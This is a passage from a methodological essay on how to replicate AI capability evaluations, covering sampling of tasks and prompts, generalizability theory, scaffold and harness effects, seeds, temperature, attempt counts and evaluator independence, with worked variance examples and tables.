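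If the claim was about those models, a replication would recruit new novices and give them the same models. A trial with a late-2026 model would be an extension, because it would change the treatment. A large benefit in that trial would not show that Hong and colleagues had been wrong, since a newer model might help where an older one did not. If they had claimed that current AI systems in general give novices no help, a newer system might count as another sample of those systems, and a large benefit could be evidence against the claim. Kelly and colleagues define replication as an independent team testing the same question with new participants and settings. This allows both readings, because a trial with a newer model might test the same question or a new one.

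Even a team with the original models would have trouble drawing participants from the original population. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected a complete novice to benefit little from AI at first and possibly much more after six months of learning to use it. People with no laboratory experience in late 2026 may have used AI far more than similar people in 2025. The comparison group changes as well, because AI is now part of many ordinary tools, and participants who are supposed to work without it can cheat. A new trial of the same model might therefore find a different effect because the participants or the comparison group had changed.

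If the model is updated during the trial, and some participants use it before the update and others after, they do not all receive the same treatment. If everyone gets the update at the same time, Paskov and colleagues note, the comparison between groups may still be sound, but the trial then measures the effect of a changing product over a particular period. To replicate that trial, a second team would have to give its participants the same versions in the same order.

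The best design for a repeat might have three groups, one with the 2025 models, one with a 2026 model and one with no AI. Comparing the 2025-model group with the no-AI group would replicate the original trial as closely as is now possible, and comparing the 2026-model group with the no-AI group would extend it. Because all three groups would come from the same pool of participants at the same time, a difference between the two AI groups could not be due to a general rise in people's skill with AI.

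Few teams have the resources to do this well. A trial would need roughly 320 people in each of three groups, or 960 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. The median trial that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had 110 participants.

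## Must the tasks and prompts be drawn afresh?

Anyone who repeats an uplift trial expects to recruit new participants. It is less obvious that a team repeating an evaluation should replace the tasks or the prompt, since it can run the same files again. Psychologists have similarly argued for half a century about whether they need to sample an experiment's materials as carefully as its participants.

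### Words as a sample

In *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973), the psychologist Herbert H. Clark criticised how his colleagues analysed experiments on language. They drew conclusions about the language as a whole, although their statistics treated the words as a fixed factor and only the participants as a random one.

Suppose a psychologist times people recognising 20 nouns and 20 verbs, to find out which kind of word is easier. In truth, nouns and verbs are equally easy on average, but recognition times for individual words vary with a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds. One list will therefore happen to contain somewhat easier words than the other. The gap between the lists has a standard deviation of

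40 × √(2/20) ≈ 12.6 milliseconds.

If the group is so large that differences between people add a standard error of only 4 milliseconds, the psychologist will call any gap above about 8 milliseconds significant. A gap that large will appear about 55% of the time, although the intended false-positive rate is 5%. Recruiting more people makes the problem worse, because smaller gaps then count as significant while the word lists remain just as unbalanced. Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that in extreme cases the false-positive rate was at least ten times the intended one.

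Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, found the same habit in social psychology. To measure attitudes to race, for example, researchers show participants photographs of particular Black and White people, but their analysis rarely accounts for the fact that they could have used others. Judd, Westfall and Kenny show that this can seriously bias the results, and they recommend *mixed models*, a family of statistical methods that can treat both the participants and the photographs as samples.

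In *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, the same three psychologists later argued that even a direct replication should use a new but comparable set of stimuli, and often a larger one. Machery's account fits this advice because he treats the 15 Salzburg problems as a sample.

Raaijmakers and colleagues argued in *How to Deal with "The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy"* (1999) that psychologists had often misunderstood Clark's criticism. If an experimenter matches the nouns and verbs for length and familiarity, an unlucky choice of words distorts the comparison much less, but matching does not show that the result would hold for other words.

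In an AI evaluation, the tasks correspond to Clark's words, and the runs to his participants. An evaluator who does 1,000 runs of each of 40 tasks is like a psychologist who recruits 1,000 people to read the same 40 words. If the evaluator is comparing two models on the same tasks, an unusually easy set will raise both scores. But a developer deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold relies on that model's score alone, so the effect of an easy set doesn't cancel out.

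### The listed questions and the questions they stand for

A score of 60% on 100 questions can describe those 100 questions or all questions of that kind. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call a model's performance on the fixed set of test questions *benchmark accuracy* and its performance on all potential questions similar to those *generalized accuracy*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published their report in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3.

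Suppose a model always gets the same 60 of the 100 questions right and the other 40 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 60%, and running the same questions again would not change it. Its generalized accuracy is still uncertain, because another 100 questions might include more of the kind it can't answer. If the original questions were a random sample, the 95% interval would run from about 50% to 70%.

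In Machery's terms, a repeat with new questions is a replication if the claim is about generalized accuracy, because the questions are then a random factor. If the claim is about benchmark accuracy, the questions are a fixed factor and the repeat is an extension.

To estimate generalized accuracy, Keller and colleagues use a *generalized linear mixed model*. The simplest version of such a model is

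log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*,

where *p* is the chance that an AI system answers a question correctly, *a* is the system's ability and *d* is the question's difficulty. The analyst estimates an ability for each system and treats the difficulties as draws from a bell-shaped distribution. Averaging *p* over that whole distribution gives the generalized accuracy, which therefore takes account of questions that nobody put in the test.

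Keller and colleagues applied this method to 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks and compared it with simpler methods. The methods gave similar scores but different margins of error. Intervals were wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy, so a difference between two models could be significant on the benchmark's own questions but not on questions of that kind in general. The commonly used standard error, which is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. The mixed model gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy, but it relies on more assumptions.

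The mixed model also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. One part consisted of word problems about simple tables, and the other asked whether arguments were logically valid. The models were more consistent on each table question than on each logic question, but their performance varied more between table questions. A second team would therefore learn relatively more from new questions for the table problems, and relatively more from extra runs for the logic problems.

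New questions have to be comparable to the old ones, and human judgement may be a poor guide to whether they are. Keller and colleagues found that on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions, the difficulty that question writers assigned was only weakly related to the difficulty for the models. A second team that matched its tasks by human ratings could produce an easier or harder set without realising it.

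### How much does the wording matter?

New prompts belong to the original population only if the request stays the same. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) requires alternative prompts to keep the task, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method unchanged. A prompt that adds a hint about a network's layout would not qualify, because the hint makes the network easier to attack.

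Early results suggested that a prompt's wording could greatly affect a model's score. In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues reported that changing only a prompt's formatting could shift a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That was an extreme case, and the models tested are now old.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in popular benchmarks in ways that should not change the answers. They added typos, stray spaces or quotation marks, and extra material such as emotional phrases, and had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions. Human and AI judges checked samples of the altered questions and found that 99.8% preserved all the crucial information. The main comparison covered GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks.

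The effects depended on the model and the type of change. The figures below are for the most harmful change of each type, averaged over the six benchmarks, so they overstate the effect of a typical change.

| Type of change | Fall in accuracy, Claude Opus 4.5 (points) | Fall in accuracy, GPT-5 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, spacing and other changes to words | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Stray characters around the question | 1.9 | 0.8 |
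| Added material | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 |

A single alteration changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Romanou and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in whether a model answered correctly came from changes in the prompt rather than from stable differences between questions. Prompt changes accounted for about half of the variation for most of the open-weight models, and over a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They describe these shares as upper bounds because they ran each version only once and could not separate the effect of the prompt from chance variation between runs.

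Messing found much smaller effects with more careful prompts. He tested three models on 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with four prompts and three temperatures, and ran each combination eight times. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across the prompts. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the final score, and the terms involving prompts accounted for 2.7%.

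Messing had also tried a fifth prompt, which omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the answers were too long and were cut off. He excluded this prompt because it broke his rule about answer format. If he had kept it and marked the incomplete answers wrong, the prompts' share of the variance would have risen to 70%, so the result depends heavily on which prompts are counted as part of the population. Excluding the faulty prompt is reasonable if the claim is about competent instructions, but a second team testing a claim about whatever ordinary users type should include some bad prompts.

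Hardy and Kim (2026) also found prompts less important than the material. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, they had 16 models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons, then compared the ratings with how much the pupils learned. The choice of model and prompt together accounted for only 15% of the error.

All three studies mainly concern short questions or ratings, so they are weak evidence about an agent that attacks a network for hours. A poor instruction might send such an agent in the wrong direction at the start, or it might hardly matter after the agent has read hundreds of tool outputs. The studies also concern ordinary wordings, whereas a prompt that evaluators picked for its high score does not represent other prompts.

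### Dividing up the error

Evaluators can compare the effects of tasks, prompts and runs with *generalizability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues published in 1972. It separates measurement error by source, whereas classical test theory puts all of it into one term (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025, *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*). Researchers first estimate how much scores vary from task to task, from rater to rater and so on, then use those estimates to predict how precise a different design would be.

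When a model attempts every task with every prompt, the standard error (SE) of its mean score is given by

SE² = *V*t/*n*t + *V*p/*n*p + *V*tp/(*n*t *n*p) + *V*r/(*n*t *n*p *n*r).

*V*t is the variance between tasks, which is large if some are much easier than others. *V*p is the variance between prompts. *V*tp is the interaction between task and prompt, which is large if a prompt that helps with one task hinders another. *V*r is the variance between runs of the same task with the same prompt. The *n*s are the number of tasks, the number of prompts, and the number of runs per task-prompt combination.

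The formula treats the tasks and prompts as random samples from large populations. It also omits graders, which can add error that extra tasks will not remove, as *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out.

To see how the formula works, suppose that *V*t is 0.09, *V*p is 0.004, *V*tp is 0.02 and *V*r is 0.10. These are invented numbers, but they are consistent with a model that succeeds in about 31% of runs. A team gives this model 40 tasks with one prompt and runs each task ten times. Then

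SE² = 0.00225 + 0.004 + 0.0005 + 0.00025 = 0.007,

so the standard error is about 0.084, or 8.4 percentage points. If the team uses ten prompts and runs each task once with each prompt, it still needs 400 runs, but now

SE² = 0.00225 + 0.0004 + 0.00005 + 0.00025 = 0.00295,

and the standard error falls to about 0.054.

The table compares these designs with two others.

| Tasks | Prompts | Runs per combination | Total runs | Standard error |
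|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 10 | 400 | 0.084 |
| 40 | 1 | 100 | 4,000 | 0.082 |
| 400 | 1 | 1 | 400 | 0.067 |
| 40 | 10 | 1 | 400 | 0.054 |

Doing ten times as many runs with the same tasks and prompt adds almost no precision. Using ten times as many tasks helps more, but relying on a single prompt still limits precision.

If the claim is only about the 40 listed tasks, differences in their difficulty no longer count as error, so the first term drops out. With ten prompts, the standard error is then about 0.026.

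Evaluators can also make a broad claim look precise by counting only the variation between runs. In the design with one prompt, this would give a standard error of 0.016 and a margin of about 3 points either way, but the margin should be about 16 points if the claim covers other tasks and prompts. Messing found real examples. In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI calculated intervals by resampling attempts at each problem, and acknowledged that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, also counts only the variation between reruns. Its published intervals separated 4 of 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs once Messing allowed for variation between tasks and between harnesses.

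The invented variances also help to explain how prompts can account for half the variance in one study and under 3% in another. Romanou and colleagues' method would combine *V*p, *V*tp and *V*r, because all three make a single task's result vary from one prompt to the next. In the example, they add up to 58% of the total variance, although *V*p alone is 2%. Messing measured how much prompts contributed to the error in an average over many questions and runs, where most of the interaction and run variance cancels out.

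Rerunning a test has a limited effect on real benchmarks too. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found intraclass correlations between 0.59 and 0.95 on a coding benchmark, depending on the model. An intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in single-run scores that comes from stable differences between tasks. Even unlimited reruns would therefore reduce the standard error by only about 23% at the low end of this range and by less than 3% at the high end.

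Messing compared two ways to allocate the same number of runs on MMLU. One was to run each question three times, and the other was to add new questions first, then new prompts once the questions ran out. Repeating the questions produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error.

### Which part should a second team redraw first?

A replication need not redraw every random factor, but the factors the second team redraws determine which disagreements it could find. Suppose the first team used 40 tasks, one prompt and ten runs, and the second team uses the same number of each. With the invented variances, chance alone would produce the following differences between their scores.

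| What the second team redraws | Typical difference (standard deviation) | Range covering 95% of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Runs only | 2.2 points | 4 points either way |
| Runs and tasks | 7.7 points | 15 points either way |
| Runs and prompt | 9.7 points | 19 points either way |
| Runs, tasks and prompt | 11.8 points | 23 points either way |

If the second team redraws only the runs, the two scores will nearly always agree to within 4 points. That agreement is useful evidence about the first team's result on its own tasks, but very weak evidence about other tasks and prompts, because variation between runs makes up less than 4% of the squared error in the broad claim. A gap of 12 points would be alarming in this repeat, but ordinary if the second team had also redrawn the tasks and prompts.

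A replication should first redraw the factor that contributes most to the error in the original design, which may not be the factor with the largest variance. In the example, the variance across tasks is over 20 times the variance across prompts, but the first team averaged over 40 tasks and used only one prompt. The prompt therefore contributes 0.004 to the squared error, while the tasks contribute 0.00225. The second team should change the prompt first and preferably try several, which also takes much less work than building new tasks.

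This order would change if the first team's claim were only about its own prompt. The prompt would then be fixed, and tasks would account for 75% of the remaining squared error. The order would also change if prompts made as little difference as they did on MMLU. Scores there varied across the four prompts with a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points, and a spread that small would reduce the prompt term in the example from 0.004 to about 0.00005. Since the variances differ between evaluations, Messing recommends estimating them in a small pilot study before allocating the rest of the budget.

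### When the list itself is the target

One can object that some tasks matter in themselves. A government might want to know whether a model can break into the control system its own power stations use, and have no interest in how the model does against industrial systems in general. Likewise, a claim that Mythos Preview can complete The Last Ones would still be true if the model failed on every other range. For such claims, a fixed list of tasks is the right thing to measure, and a team that replaced the tasks would be answering a different question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of Keller and colleagues' work, accepts that there is "no one-size-fits-all formula" and lets evaluators choose a measure that suits their goals, provided they state which one they used.

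Most dangerous-capability tasks are proxies. Finding the hidden text in one of AISI's 71 capture-the-flag exercises is harmless in itself, but the exercises matter because they may indicate what a model could do to real systems. A developer that uses its score to decide that a model is safe to release is relying on a claim about more than the listed tasks, even if it says the score describes only those, so it needs to allow for variation between tasks.

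A single task, however long and realistic, is a poor basis for a broader claim about a success rate. With one task, one prompt and ten runs, the invented variances give a standard error of about 35 percentage points, so a score of 30% would be compatible with almost any average success rate for attacks of that kind.

Evaluators can also fix the types of task and sample the tasks within each type. For a Chinese writing exam that always contains stories and emails, Song and colleagues treated those two types as fixed and the particular stories and emails as samples. A cyber evaluation could similarly fix a list of skills, such as finding a weakness and stealing passwords, and use new tasks for each skill in each repeat. Fixing the types might not remove much of the error. In Messing's MMLU study, differences between subject categories accounted for 7.7% of the variance of the final score, and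 differences between questions within a category accounted for 72.2%.

Even when only the listed tasks matter, a team may have to replace them once they become public, because developers may train later models on the solutions, deliberately or not. An old snapshot's weights are fixed, so it can't learn the solutions through training, but an agent with internet access could look them up during a run. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST started a programme in July 2026 that tests models on datasets their developers can't see.

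Keeping tasks secret makes them usable for longer, but it also makes the broader claim harder to check, because people who have never seen the tasks can't write comparable ones. Evaluators could reduce this problem by publishing their procedure for writing tasks, along with a few retired examples, while keeping the current tasks secret. A second team could then follow the same procedure to write its own tasks.

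## Must the scaffold and sampling settings be varied?

A second team can write new tasks by following the first team's procedure, but there is rarely a procedure for building new scaffolds. Engineers usually build a single scaffold, adjust it until it works, and use it for every task, so the result depends on that scaffold no matter how many runs they do. Whether a replication should use a different scaffold depends on what the first team claimed. The choice matters more when changing the scaffold changes scores a lot.

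### How a scaffold changes the test

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games whose rules players must work out without instructions. The score compares the number of actions they take with a human baseline. The games test general reasoning, not a dangerous skill, but the effect of changing the scaffold is unusually well documented.

GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the ARC-AGI-3 games at first. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out each game afresh at every turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead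 of dropping it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

A scaffold can also change the question the model answers. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested a "map-reduce" scaffold, which splits a question into parts, sends each part to a separate call to the model (a "worker"), and combines the answers. Many of the questions were multiple-choice, but the workers rarely saw the options. In a check of 150 questions, 75 had recognisable options when they entered the scaffold, but no more than five still had them at any one worker position. The workers mostly answered open-ended questions, and a final call turned their answers into a choice.

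### What the controlled comparisons found

Gringras tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds, giving 60,112 scored answers. The map-reduce scaffold lowered the average safety score by 7.3 percentage points. The ReAct scaffold and a scaffold in which a second copy of the model criticised the first each lowered it by 0.8 points.

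The answer format often mattered more than the scaffold. When models answered the same questions in their own words instead of choosing from a list, their scores rose by 4.8 points on bias and 19.6 points on sycophancy, and fell by 9.2 points on a test of general knowledge. The two formats needed different scoring methods, so these gaps don't show that the models behaved more or less safely.

These benchmarks measure how models tend to behave, so the figures are a poor guide to how much a scaffold affects a model's ability to attack a network. The averages also hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. *MedicalHarness* (2026) counts this kind of interaction between model and harness as part of the harness's effect, because otherwise a scaffold that helped one model as much as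 it hurt another would appear to make no difference.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found larger gaps on harder tasks. It tested five models on 139 questions that require browsing the web, reading files or running code. Each model attempted every question three times in each of three scaffolds. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with a scaffold that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. GPT-5.5's scores varied by only 6 points across the three scaffolds. The most capable Anthropic model gained the most on the harder questions, although Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models.

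The 28-point gap for Opus excludes attempts that a software fault interrupted. If those attempts are counted as failures, the gap is 14 points. Excluding them could exaggerate the gap if the fault tended to occur on harder questions. The ReAct scaffold also had different tools from the other two, so the tools may explain some of its disadvantage.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found much smaller effects. It ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The task explained 32% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7%, and the scaffold 0.3%. In Gringras's data, the scaffold explained 0.5%.

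Shares like these can make scaffolds look less important than they are, because most of the variance in single pass-or-fail results comes from the tasks and from chance. If half of Opus's runs succeed at a rate of 84% and half at 56%, the scaffold explains only

0.14² / (0.70 × 0.30) ≈ 9%

of the variance, though a 28-point difference could easily decide whether a model crosses a threshold. A share of 0.3% is nevertheless small. It implies that the scaffolds' average scores had a standard deviation of at most 2.7 points, although one of the three models did 5.8 to 7.5 points worse in one scaffold than in the others.

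In a small study, chance can also look like a scaffold effect. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models in four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks, and found that a single model's scores differed by up to 27 points between scaffolds, which is only four tasks. When the study reran one model in one scaffold with identical settings, the score rose from 73% to 87%, a change half as large as the biggest difference between scaffolds.

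The evidence on dangerous capabilities is less controlled. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested how far 18 models without supporting software could get in attacking a corporate network. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, Claude Mythos came first with a score of 80 and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13. When the firm gave Sonnet 5 an attack harness, it rivalled Mythos. Booz Allen (2026) concludes that the real unit of cyber risk is increasingly the full system of model, harness, tools and autonomy. The firm published the ranking alongside a product for disrupting autonomous attacks, so it has a commercial interest in this finding, which independent testers should check.

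### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% in the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% in a "Provider Adapter" harness. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model decides which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its models, including retained reasoning and summaries of long conversations.

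The two headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort. The foundation's full results allow a comparison at the same level.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

On Machery's account, these are two experiments. ARC Prize states in its testing policy that the harnesses "answer different evaluation questions" and reports their results separately. It uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with its developer's own memory features. The harness is a fixed factor in both, so the 99.9% score is no reason to doubt the 62.7% score. Their average, about 81%, would not measure performance under either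 harness.

Treating scores from different harnesses as interchangeable leads to mistakes. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the benchmark's hidden games. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. That is still a very large improvement, but using the 99.9% credits Astra with gains that came from the harness.

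Someone could instead claim that Astra does well at these games in competent harnesses generally. Both harnesses might count as competent, but they would be a poor sample of competent harnesses. The foundation chose them because they differ in how they handle memory, so the gap between them doesn't show how much competent harnesses usually vary. The Provider Adapter result is enough to show that Astra can solve the games in some harness, and the lower score is not evidence against that.

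### What would make scaffolds a population?

Machery could treat the Salzburg problems as a sample because there was a recipe for writing more of them. A population of scaffolds would also need a rule for what belongs in it and a way to produce new members. To claim an average success rate, evaluators must also specify how likely each kind of scaffold is. The average for a population split evenly between minimal and elaborate scaffolds will differ from the average for one in which one scaffold in ten is elaborate.

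Existing scaffolds do not form a population like this. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) tried to estimate how much scores vary between scaffolds across several benchmarks, but most of the scaffolds appeared in only one benchmark. Its estimate was therefore sensitive to which combinations of benchmark and scaffold it included.

The rule must also specify what the builders may know about the tasks. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one ARC-AGI-3 game with a hand-designed harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. If a population includes scaffolds built for the test tasks, their scores may reveal little about how the model would do on new tasks.

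*AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes close to sampling scaffolds from a defined population. Strong models wrote scaffolds to help a weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini, answer questions about what people believe and want. Each builder received the same instructions and 5% of the questions with their answers, and could revise its scaffold any number of times. The researchers then tested each finished scaffold on the full set of questions. They repeated each combination of builder and coding environment three times, so every repeat drew another scaffold from the same procedure.

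GPT-5.4-mini scored 48.8% without a scaffold and 76.3% on average with one. The standard deviation between repeats averaged 3.6 points, but in one combination the best and worst scaffolds differed by 20.1 points. Qian and colleagues found the largest differences where builders had replaced some of the model's reasoning with fixed rules in code, because one error in a rule could affect hundreds of answers. Scaffolds that relied only on prompts were more consistent but helped less.

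Scores varied more between builders than between repeat scaffolds from the same builder. The study had 11 builders, counting each reasoning effort of the same model as a separate builder, and the standard deviation of their average scores was about 9.4 points. Two scaffolds from the same builder would typically differ by about 5 points, and two from different builders by about 14. If the claim covers other builders, a replication that asks the original builder for another scaffold would miss most of the variation.

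The questions in this study have nothing to do with dangerous capabilities, so scaffolds for network attacks may vary by different amounts. But evaluators could use the same design: specify the builders' experience, working time, tools and practice tasks, then have several groups build scaffolds separately. At present, effort can differ even within one study. Starace notes that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent two to three engineer-weeks adjusting scaffolds for two of the models it tested and less on the others. If nobody has defined a population of scaffolds, it is safest to claim a result only for the scaffold used and to give that scaffold to the second team.

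### Seeds and repeated runs

Some sampling settings, though not all, can be changed without changing the claim. The clearest example is the *seed*, the number that starts the random choice of tokens. A claim about how well a model attacks networks is meant to hold across seeds, so the seed is a random factor, and a replication should use new ones.

Reusing the same seed often fails to reproduce the same output, even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable token and the seed should not matter. This is partly because computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of addition can affect the result. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server may add numbers in a different order depending on its hardware and on which other requests it is processing. If two tokens are almost equally probable,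 a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ. Tools can also cause differences, for example if a command takes longer than before and times out.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two scaffolds at two temperatures, repeating each combination ten times on 500 programming tasks. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Setting the temperature to 0 did not help; one model's scores still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Neither scaffold summarised long records. AISI's scaffold did so on The Last Ones, which might add more variation.

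A seeded rerun is a reproduction only if the whole set-up is deterministic, including the hardware, the software that runs the model, the tools and the environment. A team might achieve this with an open-weight model and a self-contained simulated network. With a commercial model, a seeded rerun will usually produce at least some new data. But if 90 of 100 transcripts match the originals word for word, the team should count only the other ten as further evidence.

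### Settings that define the claim

*Temperature* can change a model's success rate as well as the variation between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for programming, solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0 in the same scaffold. For Devstral-2, the difference between temperatures 0.2 and 0 was 0.3 percentage points, well within chance. A claim about a success rate should therefore name the temperature or a range of temperatures, and a repeat outside that range is an extension. Some developers don't let users set the temperature. Gringras set it to 0 wherever possible, but GPT-5.2 did not accept the setting, so a second team would have to rely on OpenAI to keep that model's temperature the same.

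How much reasoning effort matters can depend on the scaffold. Astra's score ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort in the Standard harness, but its scores at all six effort levels were within about 3 points of one another in the Provider Adapter. The foundation did one run at each level, so differences this small may be due to chance. Starace switched reasoning off for all five models to control costs, and the gaps between scaffolds might have been different with it on.

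A *token budget* limits how long a model can keep working, so a claim that a model fails at a task has to state the budget. Success within a small budget is good evidence that the model can succeed with a larger one, but failure within a small budget is much weaker evidence that it would fail with more. The same budget can also be more restrictive in one scaffold than in another. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. A limit of 2 million might be ample in the first but cut off many runs in the second that would have succeeded.

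The *number of attempts* also belongs in the claim. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success rises as follows.

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 10% | 18% | 64% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% | 99.5% |
| 30% | 30% | 83% | 97% | over 99.9% |

The table applies to a single task. A score over many tasks rises more slowly with extra attempts, because they add little on tasks that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. In Bjarnason and colleagues' study, DeepSWE-preview, run in the scaffold used to train it, solved 34.4% of tasks in one attempt and 52.9% in at least one of five. If every task had been equally hard, the five-attempt figure would have been about 88%. The model solved only 15.5% of tasks on all five attempts. The 52.9% is the relevant figure for assessing the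 risk from an attacker who can keep trying, though the 15.5% might be more useful for judging how dependable the model is.

Readers can easily misread a published score if they overlook the number of attempts allowed. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, notes that OpenAI reported a score of 99.2% "within four attempts" for Astra on a test of analysing compiled software. If the attempts were independent, Astra's single-attempt success rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 99.2%, so a second team that allowed one attempt and got 75% would not have contradicted the result.

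The number of attempts in the claim need not equal the number of runs in the study. If *c* of *m* runs succeed, an estimate of the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*),

where C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *m*. With three successes in ten runs, this gives about 92% for five attempts. A second team can do 50 runs and still calculate the score for five attempts, so it can make its estimate more precise without changing the claim.

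### Who runs the test

The evaluating team is part of the setting and usually a random factor, since evaluators seldom intend their result to hold only when they run the test themselves. A repeat that changes only the team must use the original scaffold and settings. ARC Prize does something similar when outsiders claim high scores with their own scaffolds. It runs selected submissions on hidden tasks, so the scaffold stays the same while the tasks and the people running the test change. For ARC-AGI-3, it accepts a score if the results on the public and hidden games are within 15 points of each other, although it expects the hidden games to be easier.

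Outsiders often can't do this with a developer's own score because they don't know how the developer produced it. The Next Web reports that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, looked for OpenAI's account of how it measured Astra's rate of false statements and found that OpenAI had not even given the number of test items. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations carry a few points of noise depending on the checkpoint, the scaffold and the run. If the claim is about one checkpoint in one scaffold, only variation between runs is noise. Calling the rest noise makes it easy to dismiss a rerun that disagrees, or to change the scaffold until the score improves.

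A developer that reruns an outsider's test knows the model better but has a stake in the result. OpenAI knew which settings suited Sol and found a real limitation in the official harness, but it also benefited from a higher score. Its result is good evidence of what Sol can do with better memory, but it doesn't test the reliability of the original score because OpenAI deliberately changed the harness.

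Teams can also be less independent than they look, which Fitelson discusses as the problem of correlated replicators. Suppose that five teams repeat an evaluation, and that the errors of any two of them have a correlation of 0.5. Their average is then only as precise as the average of

5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 1.7

independent teams. Psychologists have tried to reduce the problem by running the same study in many laboratories, but AI evaluators in different organisations may still use the same scaffold, software and advice.

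Separate teams may also use the same AI model to write their code. Gringras built most of his evaluation pipeline with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models he tested. Map-reduce still lowered safety scores in a further analysis that excluded Opus, but he says an independent team should repeat the work with a pipeline built using a different model. The large differences between builders in Qian and colleagues' study suggest that the choice of model could matter, at least when the model designs the scaffold.

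A repeat that uses the same software as the original experiment can reproduce its errors. The fault in Starace's experiment occurred because Anthropic's servers returned an error code that the published software for connecting to them could not read. The fault mostly interrupted the two scaffolds that did best with Opus on the harder questions. A second team that used the same software and counted every interrupted attempt as a failure could have found the 14-point gap again and taken it as confirmation.

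## Must the grader or scoring rule be changed?

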